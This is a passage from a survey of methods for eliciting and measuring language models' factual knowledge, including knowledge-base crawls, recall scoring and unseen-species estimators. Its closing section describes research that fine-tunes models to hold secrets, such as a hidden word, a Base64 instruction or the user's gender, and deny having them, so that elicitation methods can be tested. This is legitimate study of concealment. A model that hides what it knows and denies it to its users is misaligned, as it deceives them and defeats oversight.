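### What the crawls produced and how much of it is true

The first GPTKB crawl took 27 hours. The program queried the model on 5.8 million names, and the model returned an empty list for half of them. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The second crawl took 18 days.

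| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Cost of calls | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% |
| Neither confirmed nor refuted | 62% | 5% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% |

The accuracy figures come from samples of 1,000 statements. For each statement, a program searched the web for the subject and object and passed the top five snippets to a judge model, which was supposed to check the statement against those snippets alone. Five snippets can easily miss a true but obscure fact, so the 62% of statements in the first GPTKB that the judge could neither confirm nor refute probably include many true ones as well as invented ones.

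The share of false statements rose from 7% to 19.5% even though the model was better. Some of the increase may come from the labelling, because the judge could also choose "implausible" in the first evaluation, while the second evaluation's results include only true, plausible and false. A manual check of 100 statements from v1.5 found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. The remaining 11% were undecidable, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

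Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, applied the same idea to whole encyclopedia articles. Their program again started from Vannevar Bush, had a model write an article, and followed the article's links to new subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million articles. In a random sample of their claims, outside sources supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. In articles one step from Bush, sources supported 94.0% of claims. Six steps away, they supported 56.0% and could not settle 43.0%.

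Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main failing is "silence, not error", because so few claims turned out false. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. Their program looks up evidence by the subject's name, so a claim about an invented subject will usually be marked unsettled. The model could therefore have invented a lot even though few of its claims were refuted, and they acknowledge that they can't tell obscure knowledge from plausible fabrication with this evidence.

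### Why volume is a poor measure

The two GPTKB crawls returned almost the same number of statements, but the judge's figures imply about 31 million confirmed statements in the first and 75 million in the second. The wording of the prompt also affects the total, and therefore how much the model appears to know. Hu and colleagues added suggested ranges to the prompt because the model otherwise returned similar numbers of statements for famous and obscure subjects. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have ten statements and 66,000 have 50, both numbers that the prompt mentions, and most of the others have counts close to these.

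Chance also affects how many statements a model returns, and the same question to the same fixed model can yield nearly twice as many on one run as on another. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, it returned about 21 statements in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32.

Requiring a model to give facts also encourages it to make them up, and in a crawl the inventions lead to more questions. GPTKB contains fictional characters called Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, and an Agent 71 followed by an Agent 72, in series that can go on forever. The judge found no evidence for 17% of the entities in the first GPTKB and 11.3% of those in v1.5. Some of these are probably real but obscure. The rest add to the total at every layer, because the program asks about invented entities in the same way as real ones.

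### Whether a crawl ends and gives the same result twice

The large crawls stopped at layer ten because the researchers set that limit, so they can't show whether a crawl ever runs out of new entities. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this by running small crawls on GPT-4.1-mini, each limited to one of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. The prompt told the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic.

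All ten runs on each topic ended by themselves. The Babylon crawl took about three hours and 20 layers, and found about 1,670 entities and 11,700 statements. Its size varied little between runs, but its contents varied a lot. Giordano and Razniewski measured the overlap between the entity names in two runs, $A$ and $B$, as

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average overlap between runs was 0.33 for Babylon, which means that two runs of equal size share only about half their names. Some of the remaining names differ only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", but counting close matches raised the shared part only to 58%. The model produced statements about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, in only two of the ten runs. All these runs used temperature zero.

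Giordano and Razniewski then varied one thing at a time, always on Babylon:

| What changed | Crawls that ended | Spread in number of entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed | 10 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 10 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Language of the prompt | 7 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Model | 3 of 6 models | 0.43 | 0.27 | 50% |

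The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the language tests, the overlap and close matches are based on names machine-translated into English, and the translation itself adds differences. The last three figures for models cover only the models whose crawls ended.

Crawls about Babylon that started from the king Hammurabi and from a minor goddess differed no more than repeated crawls from the same starting entity. This suggests that the choice of Vannevar Bush as the starting entity for general knowledge mattered little, at least if general knowledge is as well connected as knowledge about Babylon. The language mattered much more. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian one had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian, German and French crawls kept producing longer names for entities they had already found, such as "government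 of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "government of Elam".

Some other models didn't finish even in English. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities and 2.5 million statements about ancient Babylon, most of them apparently invented. The entities included made-up Wikidata codes and the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. This output was more than 200 times as large as GPT-4.1-mini's, so volume is a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has. Another model, Teuken, kept adding "-mu" to one king's name, and the program counted each version as a new entity.

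Well-known entities recurred more reliably. The overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements in Wikidata, and 0.22 for entities that weren't in Wikidata. Giordano and Razniewski recommend running a crawl several times and keeping only what recurs. This removes results that appear by chance, but it keeps any mistake the model makes every time. They did not measure accuracy.

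The Babylon crawls ended within about 20 layers, which suggests that a general crawl stopped at layer $n$ should have finished every topic it had reached by layer $n-20$. GPTKB stopped at layer ten, so it may not have finished even one topic as broad as Babylon. A general crawl may finish a topic sooner because it can reach it from several directions, but the figure of 100 million still mainly reflects where the researchers stopped.

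### An audit of the larger crawl

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5 in more detail in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They compare its accuracy of about 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and conclude that benchmarks overstate the model's accuracy.

The two figures measure different things. A model can do well on MMLU by recognizing the right answer or guessing it. MMLU also covers academic subjects, while the crawl includes many villages, songs and footballers. And in the 75% figure, a true statement counts against the model if the search finds no support for it. Still, the audit shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee accuracy when a model states facts freely about obscure subjects.

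To see what kinds of errors occur, Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 statements that they couldn't verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. Nine had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure. The other nine had dubious predicates, probably because the clean-up had merged predicates with different meanings. For example, one statement gives the IMDb identification number of the television series *Connections* as its "method". Errors like this come from the pipeline and make the model look less accurate than it is.

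Accuracy in v1.5 did not clearly fall over the ten layers, although the share of entities with a Wikidata entry fell. This suggests that early errors didn't lead to more errors in later layers. But the audit checked only 100 statements per layer, so each layer's figure could easily be off by eight or nine points. In the first GPTKB, quality did fall with depth.

The knowledge base is also inconsistent. Spouse and sibling relations are symmetric, but only 16% of spouse statements and 23% of sibling statements in v1.5 appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouse statements to check whether the crawl had failed to collect them. The model gave the right person in 9% of cases, gave nothing in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. This fits the reversal curse, but it could also be because one partner in many couples is much more famous than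 the other. A simple program could infer all the missing reverse statements, but that would enlarge the knowledge base without eliciting any more knowledge from the model.

At least 2% of the entities are duplicates, judging by statements in the model's output, such as "also known as", that link them to each other. Later work suggests that the true share is much higher.

### Merging names during the crawl

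Cleaning up after the crawl can't undo the calls already made for duplicates. It also can't separate two things that share a name, because the program has already mixed their facts together. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, therefore decide what each name refers to during the crawl. In this version, GPTKB 2.0, every entity has an identification number and a short description as well as a name.

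Suppose the model states that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program retrieves the five known entities with the most similar names and shows them to a model with the statement. The only known Munich is a city, and an actor's notable work can't be a city, so the model marks this Munich as new. It also writes a description ("a 2005 historical drama thriller film"), which the program uses for a second check against entities with exactly the same name. Later questions about the film include this description so that the answers don't confuse it with the city.

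The program does this for many names at once, because going one at a time would take far too long. But if it handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" together, before either was in the knowledge base, it would store both as new. It therefore holds back similar names until it has handled the first one.

GPTKB 2.0 took 70 days and cost $6,992. GPT-5.1 supplied 38.4 million statements, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did most of the sorting and merging. The crawl produced 2.32 million different names, which the program reduced to 1.59 million entities. Counting names would have overstated the number of entities by 45%. It would also have lumped together about 132,000 entities that share a name with another. A version that goes by names alone lists 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. The eurozone actually has 21 members.

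Manual checks found that 98% of merges between identical names were correct, as were 91% of merges between different names. Accuracy also looks much better. People judged 94.5% of 200 statements true, and a judge model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 true, compared with 75.5% for v1.5. However, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the judge no longer saw the description of the subject, the share of statements judged true fell to 80.0% and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

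Hu and colleagues take this to mean that descriptions make statements easier to interpret, which makes sense, since a fact about the film *Munich* looks false when read as a fact about the city. But v1.5 had no descriptions to show its judge, so 80.0% is the fairer figure to compare with 75.5%. GPT-5.1 is also newer than GPT-4.1, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining difference, if any, comes from better merging.

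GPTKB 2.0 offers some evidence that a crawl finds entities a ready-made list would miss. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry, and human checkers verified 90.5% of those they examined from this group. If these rates hold across the whole knowledge base, it contains roughly 530,000 real entities that Wikidata lacks. Measuring the extraction gain would also require spending the same $6,992 on asking GPT-5.1 about entities from Wikidata, then counting the correct statements that only the crawl found. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison.

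*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turned the method into a web tool that can crawl any topic with almost any model. In tests on Babylon with Llama 3.3 70B, the older method found 1,561 entities and 9,533 statements on average. The new one found 662 entities and 5,191 statements, and needed over eight times as many calls per statement. On *The Big Bang Theory*, though, the new method found three times as many entities as the old one. The two methods also differ in how they recognise named entities, so merging can't be the only reason for these differences.

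The program also sometimes merges entities that are different. In a sample of 61 merges from these smaller crawls, only 78% were correct. One incorrect merge treated the German word for "sun god" as another name for the god Shamash. After merging two different things, the program never queries the model about the second one. A more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but left 1,104 Babylon entities instead of 662, with more duplicates among them.

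Merging also doesn't guarantee that a crawl will end. In the 2025 study, gpt-oss-120b finished its Babylon crawls in about an hour. In GPTKB Studio, it was still running at the six-hour limit, both with and without merging. Whether a crawl ends seems to depend on the whole setup as well as the model. Giordano and colleagues say the signs of a runaway crawl are a queue that keeps growing and a log that fills up with nearly identical names.

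### Scoring what a model volunteers

A model can achieve high accuracy by stating very little, so accuracy alone isn't a good replacement for volume. When Hu and colleagues compared models for GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 typically gave 47 statements per entity, and 83.5% of a sample were true. The much smaller GPT-5-nano was slightly more accurate, at 86.5%, but typically gave only eight statements per entity.

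In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measure both precision and recall, using what they call open knowledge evaluation. They give a model the name of an entity with the GPTKB prompt, but don't follow up on the answers. They also collect reference material on each entity from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that this material supports. Recall is the share of the material's statements that the model's answer covers. (This is a different sense of "recall" from the one contrasted with recognition.) The F1 score combines the two measures.

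A judge model makes both comparisons. To test it, Giordano and Razniewski gave it statements taken from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5%. When they replaced each object with one from a statement about a different entity, it accepted only 2.2%. This second test is a good control for accidental matches. But the judge agreed with people only 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

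Of 20 models tested on 500 random entities, Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 score, 0.452, with a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 34.9%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 84.4% and a recall of 26.4%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but a recall of only 8.9%. No model reached a recall above 35%, but this doesn't mean that the models know only a third of what there is to know, because the reference material contains about 110 statements per entity, many of which nobody would think to mention. A true statement also gets no credit if the collected pages leave it out.

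Changing the prompt can trade precision for recall. When the prompt suggested more statements, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to as much as 27.4%, while its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell from 68.6% to around 50%. So asking for more statements brings out some further knowledge, but the sources support a smaller share of the statements.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 entities that don't exist. They instructed the models to return an empty list for unknown subjects, but GPT-5.4 generated statements for 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Llama 4 Scout is also the model whose Babylon crawl produced hundreds of thousands of entities. A model that generates statements about nearly any subject will keep adding new subjects to a crawl.

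Some models have the opposite problem. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities, and its recall was 17.2%. At high effort, it returned nothing for 15 and its recall rose to 30.6%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, possibly because its safety training discourages statements about individuals. An empty or short answer to one open-ended prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and further questions may still elicit it.

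## Questioning a model until nothing new appears

When a model gives a short answer to an open-ended prompt, the obvious next step is to ask for more. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a long conversation of such requests with more structured procedures on the same fixed model. They collected statements about a given topic (deep learning, machine learning systems or probabilistic methods) instead of following names from entity to entity as a crawl does. Their main model was Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

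### Four ways to keep asking

Yang and colleagues tested four strategies:

- In the simplest, the program asks the model to list everything it knows about the topic and then repeatedly asks "What else?". The whole conversation stays in the context.
- In self-critique, the program shows the model the statements collected so far and asks which theories, edge cases or principles are missing or too superficial. The model then lists only new points.
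- In the recursive tree, the model divides the topic into $W$ categories and each category into $W$ subtopics. The program questions the model about each of the $W^2$ subtopics separately. The trees had 4, 9 or 25 subtopics.
- With parallel personas, the model first describes 3, 10 or 20 kinds of expert on the topic. In each turn it answers as each expert in turn, sees what all of them have contributed, and gives five new specialised points.

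Three filters then process the output. The first turns each statement into a vector and measures the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It merges two statements if their similarity is above 0.92. The second handles similarities between 0.70 and 0.92 by having a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, decide whether one statement makes the other redundant. The third uses the same judge to remove statements that aren't substantive knowledge of the topic. For example, it removes "Deep learning uses optimizers" as too generic but keeps a statement of a particular optimizer's default settings.

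The redundancy rule is lenient because the judge is told to keep both statements if one is more specific than the other. For example, "gradient clipping prevents exploding gradients" and a longer version that explains how can count as two pieces of knowledge. With the widest tree, the first two filters removed only 2.9% of the raw statements on average. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse output, but it could also mean that the filters missed many duplicates.

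Questioning stops when a turn adds less than 1% to the collection, less than 10% of the turn's statements are new, fewer than three are new, or the program reaches 15 turns. Yang and colleagues call this saturation, but the model can still be able to produce many new statements when questioning stops. For example, if a collection already holds 5,000 statements, the 1% rule ends the questioning after a turn that adds 49 new ones.

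### Why the tree found more

The table gives yields for Llama-3.1-405B, averaged over the three topics, as multiples of the smallest tree's final output. The last column divides each yield by the number of subtopics or personas.

| Strategy | Subtopics or personas | Yield | Yield for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What else?" | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Self-critique | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Tree | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
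| Tree | 9 | 2.15 | 0.24 |
| Tree | 25 | 5.98 | 0.24 |
| Personas | 3 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| Personas | 10 | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| Personas | 20 | 4.19 | 0.21 |

The widest tree produced about six times as much as the smallest and about 20 times as much as asking "What else?" (Both simple strategies are below 0.3 in the paper's text, but self-critique is at 0.32 in its detailed results.) Yang and colleagues conclude that even a very capable model needs explicit structure to reach its less common knowledge.

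In the last column, a conversation about one narrow subtopic yields about as much as a conversation about the whole of deep learning. That suggests a simpler explanation. Each conversation seems to stop yielding new material at about a quarter of the reference set, and the widest tree recovers the most mostly because it holds 25 conversations. The tree does contribute something, because its conversations hardly overlap, whereas 25 fresh "What else?" conversations about deep learning would probably keep returning to the same famous facts. But Yang and colleagues report no such comparison, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from the subtopics and how much from the extra questioning.

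Token use affects the other comparisons too. Below about 100,000 tokens, 20 personas produced more than the widest tree, and the tree produced more only with a larger budget. A single conversation of at most 15 turns uses far fewer tokens than 25 of them, so the final totals don't compare the strategies at the same number of tokens.

The absolute numbers are also uncertain. In a later experiment, the widest tree got about 4,000 valid statements per topic from the same model. If it got as many in the first experiment, the "What else?" conversation produced just under 200, and the three personas, with a yield of 1.42, produced more than 900. But three personas who each give five points a turn for 15 turns can produce at most 225. Either the personas ignored the limit of five, or the widest tree produced much less in the first experiment than in the later one.

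The simple strategies probably stall partly because models are worse at listing the members of a set than at recognising them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted the rule. With whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", the scores were 1.00 and 0.79. Lack of knowledge can't explain these gaps, since every candidate was in the prompt.

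Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in finished lists. Models detected a wrongly added item six to seven times as often as a missing one, or about three times as often after a correction for false alarms. This is a problem for self-critique, which depends on detecting what is missing. But the models in those tests had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on the rule-based lists, so a reasoning model might be better than Llama at criticising its own list.

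Asking a model for something different can work well over short runs. *NoveltyBench* (2025) compared several ways to get varied answers to the same request. Asking for a different answer, with the earlier ones still in context, worked better than sampling again or rewording the prompt, and it made three models' answers roughly as varied as those of human writers.

### Larger models and a specialised one

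Yang and colleagues then used the widest tree to compare models. They pooled the valid statements from all the models in a comparison, merged the duplicates, and defined a model's recall as its share of the pool. They defined accuracy as the share of a model's distinct statements that passed the last filter. Average recall was 27.3% for the Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 36.9% for the one with 70 billion and 39.0% for the one with 405 billion. Their accuracy was 81.2%, 89.0% and 87.7%, respectively.

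They call this a knowledge scaling law, but nearly all of the gain came between the two smaller models. On deep learning, the 70-billion model produced more valid statements than the largest one, 3,746 compared with 3,589. (An appendix gives different figures for the separate topics, with the same averages, and there the largest model leads on all three.)

They also compared the general version of Qwen2.5-7B with a version specialised for writing code:

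| | Deep learning | Machine learning systems | Probabilistic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, general | 57.7% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Recall, code | 42.2% | 40.4% | 34.0% |
| First-turn accuracy, general | 92.3% | 94.1% | 85.2% |
| First-turn accuracy, code | 96.4% | 97.0% | 72.3% |
| Final accuracy, general | 89.2% | 90.1% | 81.0% |
| Final accuracy, code | 86.4% | 88.4% | 60.1% |

On the two topics close to programming, the code model was more accurate at first but less accurate by the end. On probabilistic methods, it was worse throughout. Yang and colleagues had predicted this from Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helps with the first try more than with many tries. They describe their result as an independent replication, which goes too far. Code models usually also go through a lot of further training on code, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that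 training from the effect of reinforcement learning.

### What the recall figures measure

The recall of the two Qwen models adds up to 99.9% on deep learning, 101.8% on machine learning systems and 100.7% on probabilistic methods. A statement that both models produce counts towards the recall of each, so any overlap should push the sum above 100%. Taken literally, these figures mean that two versions of the same model share almost no knowledge of deep learning.

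The same thing happened with three small models from different developers. Together they produced 8,994 valid statements about deep learning, and merging the duplicates left 8,919. The filters probably often fail to match a fact when two models word it differently or combine it with different details, because three models trained on much the same public writing are unlikely to agree on less than 1% of a standard subject. If so, a model's recall is little more than its share of all the statements produced, and adding a model that produces more statements would lower the recall of all the others.

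Measuring recall accurately requires a complete list of what there is to know. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,183 sets of knowledge whose members can be listed in full. To measure the effect of model size, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses questions with known answers about subjects of varying obscurity, so a model can't raise its score by writing more.

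Results for the same model also vary a lot between experiments. Llama-3.1-8B was tested with the same tree of questions in both the comparison of sizes and the comparison of developers. On probabilistic methods, it produced 2,968 valid statements in the first and 2,208 in the second. That difference of 760 is larger than the gap of 635 between Llama-3.1-8B and the 405-billion model on the same topic. The general Qwen model's accuracy on probabilistic methods was 81.0% in one experiment and 93.5% in another. Some of the differences between developers' models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training data, are no larger than these differences between experiments.

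### A relevance check is not a truth check

The word "accuracy" is misleading here. The judge's instructions require factual correctness, among other things, but the judge can check statements only against its own parametric knowledge. The filter can remove vague or irrelevant statements and obvious mistakes, but it will miss any false statement that matches the judge's own errors, and it may pass confident, technical-sounding inventions. Saeed and Razniewski, by contrast, compared sampled claims with outside sources.

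Yang and colleagues checked the judge against machine learning researchers, who graded 96 statements without seeing its verdicts. The judge had accepted half of the statements. The researchers accepted 47 of those 48 and nine of the 48 it had rejected, so they agreed with the judge on 89.6% of the statements.

Yang and colleagues report no factual errors among the resulting 56 statements. The researchers confirmed 45 as correct and marked the other 11, about a fifth, as "niche but plausible", which leaves open whether they are true. The researchers had also already accepted all 56 as valid, so the count would exclude any falsehood they had recognised. Even a random sample of 56 with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, because at that rate roughly one such sample in 18 would contain no errors ($0.95^{56} \approx 0.06$).

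Yang and colleagues define a model's "extractable knowledge frontier" as the set of valid statements that a given pipeline would obtain if its budget grew without limit. They describe this frontier as dependent on the pipeline, not a fixed property of the model. Their results show no sign of a limit, since the yield was still growing in proportion to the number of subtopics at the widest tree they tried.

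### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, use his table to illustrate a method that I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956. One alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

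$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \ldots - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

The method works because rare species that turned up once or twice are evidence of similar ones that happened not to turn up at all. Suppose a species appears $\lambda$ times on average in a sample of this size. If the catches are independent, the probability of catching it exactly $i$ times is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$. The probability of missing it in the first sample and catching it in a second one of equal size is

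$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \ldots$$

The terms on the right are the probabilities of having caught the species exactly once, twice and three times in the first sample. Summed over all species, the expected number of new ones is therefore the expected number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. If $n_i$ is the number of items seen $i$ times and the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the estimate becomes

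$$U(t) = t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \ldots$$

Suppose someone gives a model the same prompt 245 times and gets one correct item each time. The answers contain 175 distinct items, of which 120 appear once, 40 twice and 15 three times. Another 245 answers should add about $120-40+15=95$ new items.

Eriksson (2026) solved an open problem in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* by deriving an error interval for this kind of prediction. When the new sample is as large as the old one, the variance is roughly the number of items seen plus the predicted number of new ones. Here that is $175+95=270$, so the standard deviation is about 16 and a 95% interval runs from about 63 to 127.

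The formula fails when the new sample is much larger than the old one. If the new sample is five times as large, the formula gives $600-1{,}000+1{,}875=1{,}475$ new items, which is impossible because the new sample would contain only 1,225 answers. The powers of $t$ grow so fast that a few frequently seen items dominate the result. Cutting the series off at a fixed point doesn't solve this, because the last term kept can still dominate.

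Smoothing averages over many possible cut-off points, so that the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The common version multiplies the $i$th term by the probability of at least $i$ successes in $k$ trials, each succeeding with probability $1/(1+t)$. Orlitsky and colleagues give a rule for choosing $k$, which makes it 6 in this example. The prediction for five times as many further answers then falls from 1,475 to about 250.

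Smoothing has limits too. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates can be reliable up to a value of $t$ proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method is reliable beyond that for every distribution. Eriksson tested a smoothed estimator on eight distributions, with samples of about 1,000 and $t=5$. Intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so in 0% to 90% of runs, depending on the distribution. Intervals from his own new estimator contained it about 95% of the time on seven of the eight distributions and 78% on the other.

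### KnowSum's estimates of total knowledge

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models with a method called KnowSum. KnowSum sends a model the same prompt many times, checks each item against an outside source, and merges different names for the same thing. It then counts how many items appeared once, twice and so on, and uses the smoothed formula to estimate how many have yet to appear.

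Li and colleagues asked each of nine models for 20 mathematical theorems, 30,000 times, and for 50 human diseases, 3,000 times. A theorem counted if its name matched an entry in Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites, and a disease counted if it was in a standard catalogue. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
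|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

Li and colleagues point out that the estimates change how the models rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, as expected of the newer model. They also conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge.

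But the same method estimates more theorems for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters than for GPT-4o, and over six times as many as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A better explanation is that the method measures how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 replies. A model that gives nearly the same list every time will get a low estimate, however many theorems it could name if asked about each branch of mathematics.

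Matching names also lets through items that aren't theorems. The eight most frequent "theorems" from Mistral-7B include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem", presumably because both matched reference pages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it.

Their other two applications have even less to do with parametric knowledge. One counts subject headings from biomedical papers. A heading counts if the model finds a paper with that heading by writing search queries, or if it uses supplied passages to correctly answer a question associated with that heading. The other application counts distinct replies to creative requests, such as what job a language model might dream of having. These requests have no right answer, so the count can only measure variety. DeepSeek-V3 named seven distinct jobs in 1,000 replies.

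### Predicting a hundred times as many answers

Li and colleagues tested the estimates by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new items it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. For the totals, however, they set $t$ to 100, partly because the estimates had nearly stopped rising by about $t=80$. This plateau might suggest that the model had little left to add.

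The formula produces that plateau for any model. With $k$ fixed, as $t$ grows, the smoothed estimate approaches

$$k\,n_1 - \binom{k}{2} n_2 + \binom{k}{3} n_3 - \ldots$$

In the example with 120, 40 and 15 items, the limit is 420 unseen items if $k$ is 6, 680 if $k$ is 8 and 1,200 if $k$ is 10. Li and colleagues considered these three values of $k$ and chose between them by testing predictions on hidden data. They report that their theorem estimates depend little on $k$.

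In the biomedical question-answering test, though, much of the result depended on $k$. If every item has appeared exactly once, the formula at $t=100$ multiplies the observed count by 6.8, 8.7 or 10.5, depending on which of the three values of $k$ is used. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with $k=6$, went from 2,222 headings to an estimated 14,898 (6.7 times as many), and DeepSeek-V3, with $k=8$, went from 2,290 to 19,744 (8.6 times as many). The observed counts were almost equal, and nearly all of the difference of about 5,000 between the estimates comes from the choice of $k$.

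### What happens when the prompt changes

Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and requests for more items per reply raised both the number of theorems observed and the estimated total. They interpret this as better access to the model's knowledge. But if the estimate captured everything a fixed model knows, a better prompt would raise the observed count without changing the estimated total.

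The estimated total changes with the prompt because the Good–Toulmin method assumes independent draws from a single distribution, and a new prompt creates a new distribution. Corbet's table could predict what he would catch in Malaya with the same traps, but not what he would catch in Brazil. Eriksson distinguishes "how much will we discover?" from "how much could one discover?". The estimate applies to the first question for a given prompt, and KnowSum uses it to answer the second.

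Even with a single prompt, the 20 theorems in a list aren't independent draws, because a model usually avoids repeating itself within a list and may name related theorems together. Eriksson's analysis allows for samples grouped like this. For GPT-4o's 702 theorems, his upper bound on the typical error in predicting the result of another 30,000 replies is about 30 if the names are independent and about 166 if they come in lists of 20.

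The structured strategies violate the assumption more seriously. They change the prompt with every subtopic, and several of Yang and colleagues' prompts forbid the model to repeat anything. Almost every statement, rare or common, then appears exactly once, so the formula would predict that doubling the number of questions doubles the number of statements.

One way around this is to run the entire pipeline several times from the beginning and count how many statements appear in one run, in two runs, and so on. The ten repeated crawls about ancient Babylon are samples of this kind. But each run would be a single draw of thousands of statements, so the error could be very large. Eriksson has no satisfactory way to estimate that error when the items in a group depend strongly on each other. The result would also apply only to more runs of the same pipeline. Different questions might still elicit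 knowledge that none of those runs would reach.

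## Tests with planted knowledge, and what fine-tuning reveals

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary language model knows, so it's hard to check how much an elicitation method has missed. Some researchers therefore plant the knowledge themselves. They train a model to hold a secret and deny having it, then test whether the method can find it. Because they know the secret, they can measure how often the method succeeds. They can also run the method on a model without the secret and count false positives.

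### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted secrets by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They made three families of models:

- The Taboo models play a word game. Each gives hints about one secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
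- The side-constraint model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but won't reveal it.
- The user-gender models give answers that suit a woman, or in other versions a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

The Taboo and user-gender models store their secrets in their weights, but the side-constraint model's secret is in its prompt, so that model tests concealment more than parametric knowledge.

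Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the training had worked. On tasks that require the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

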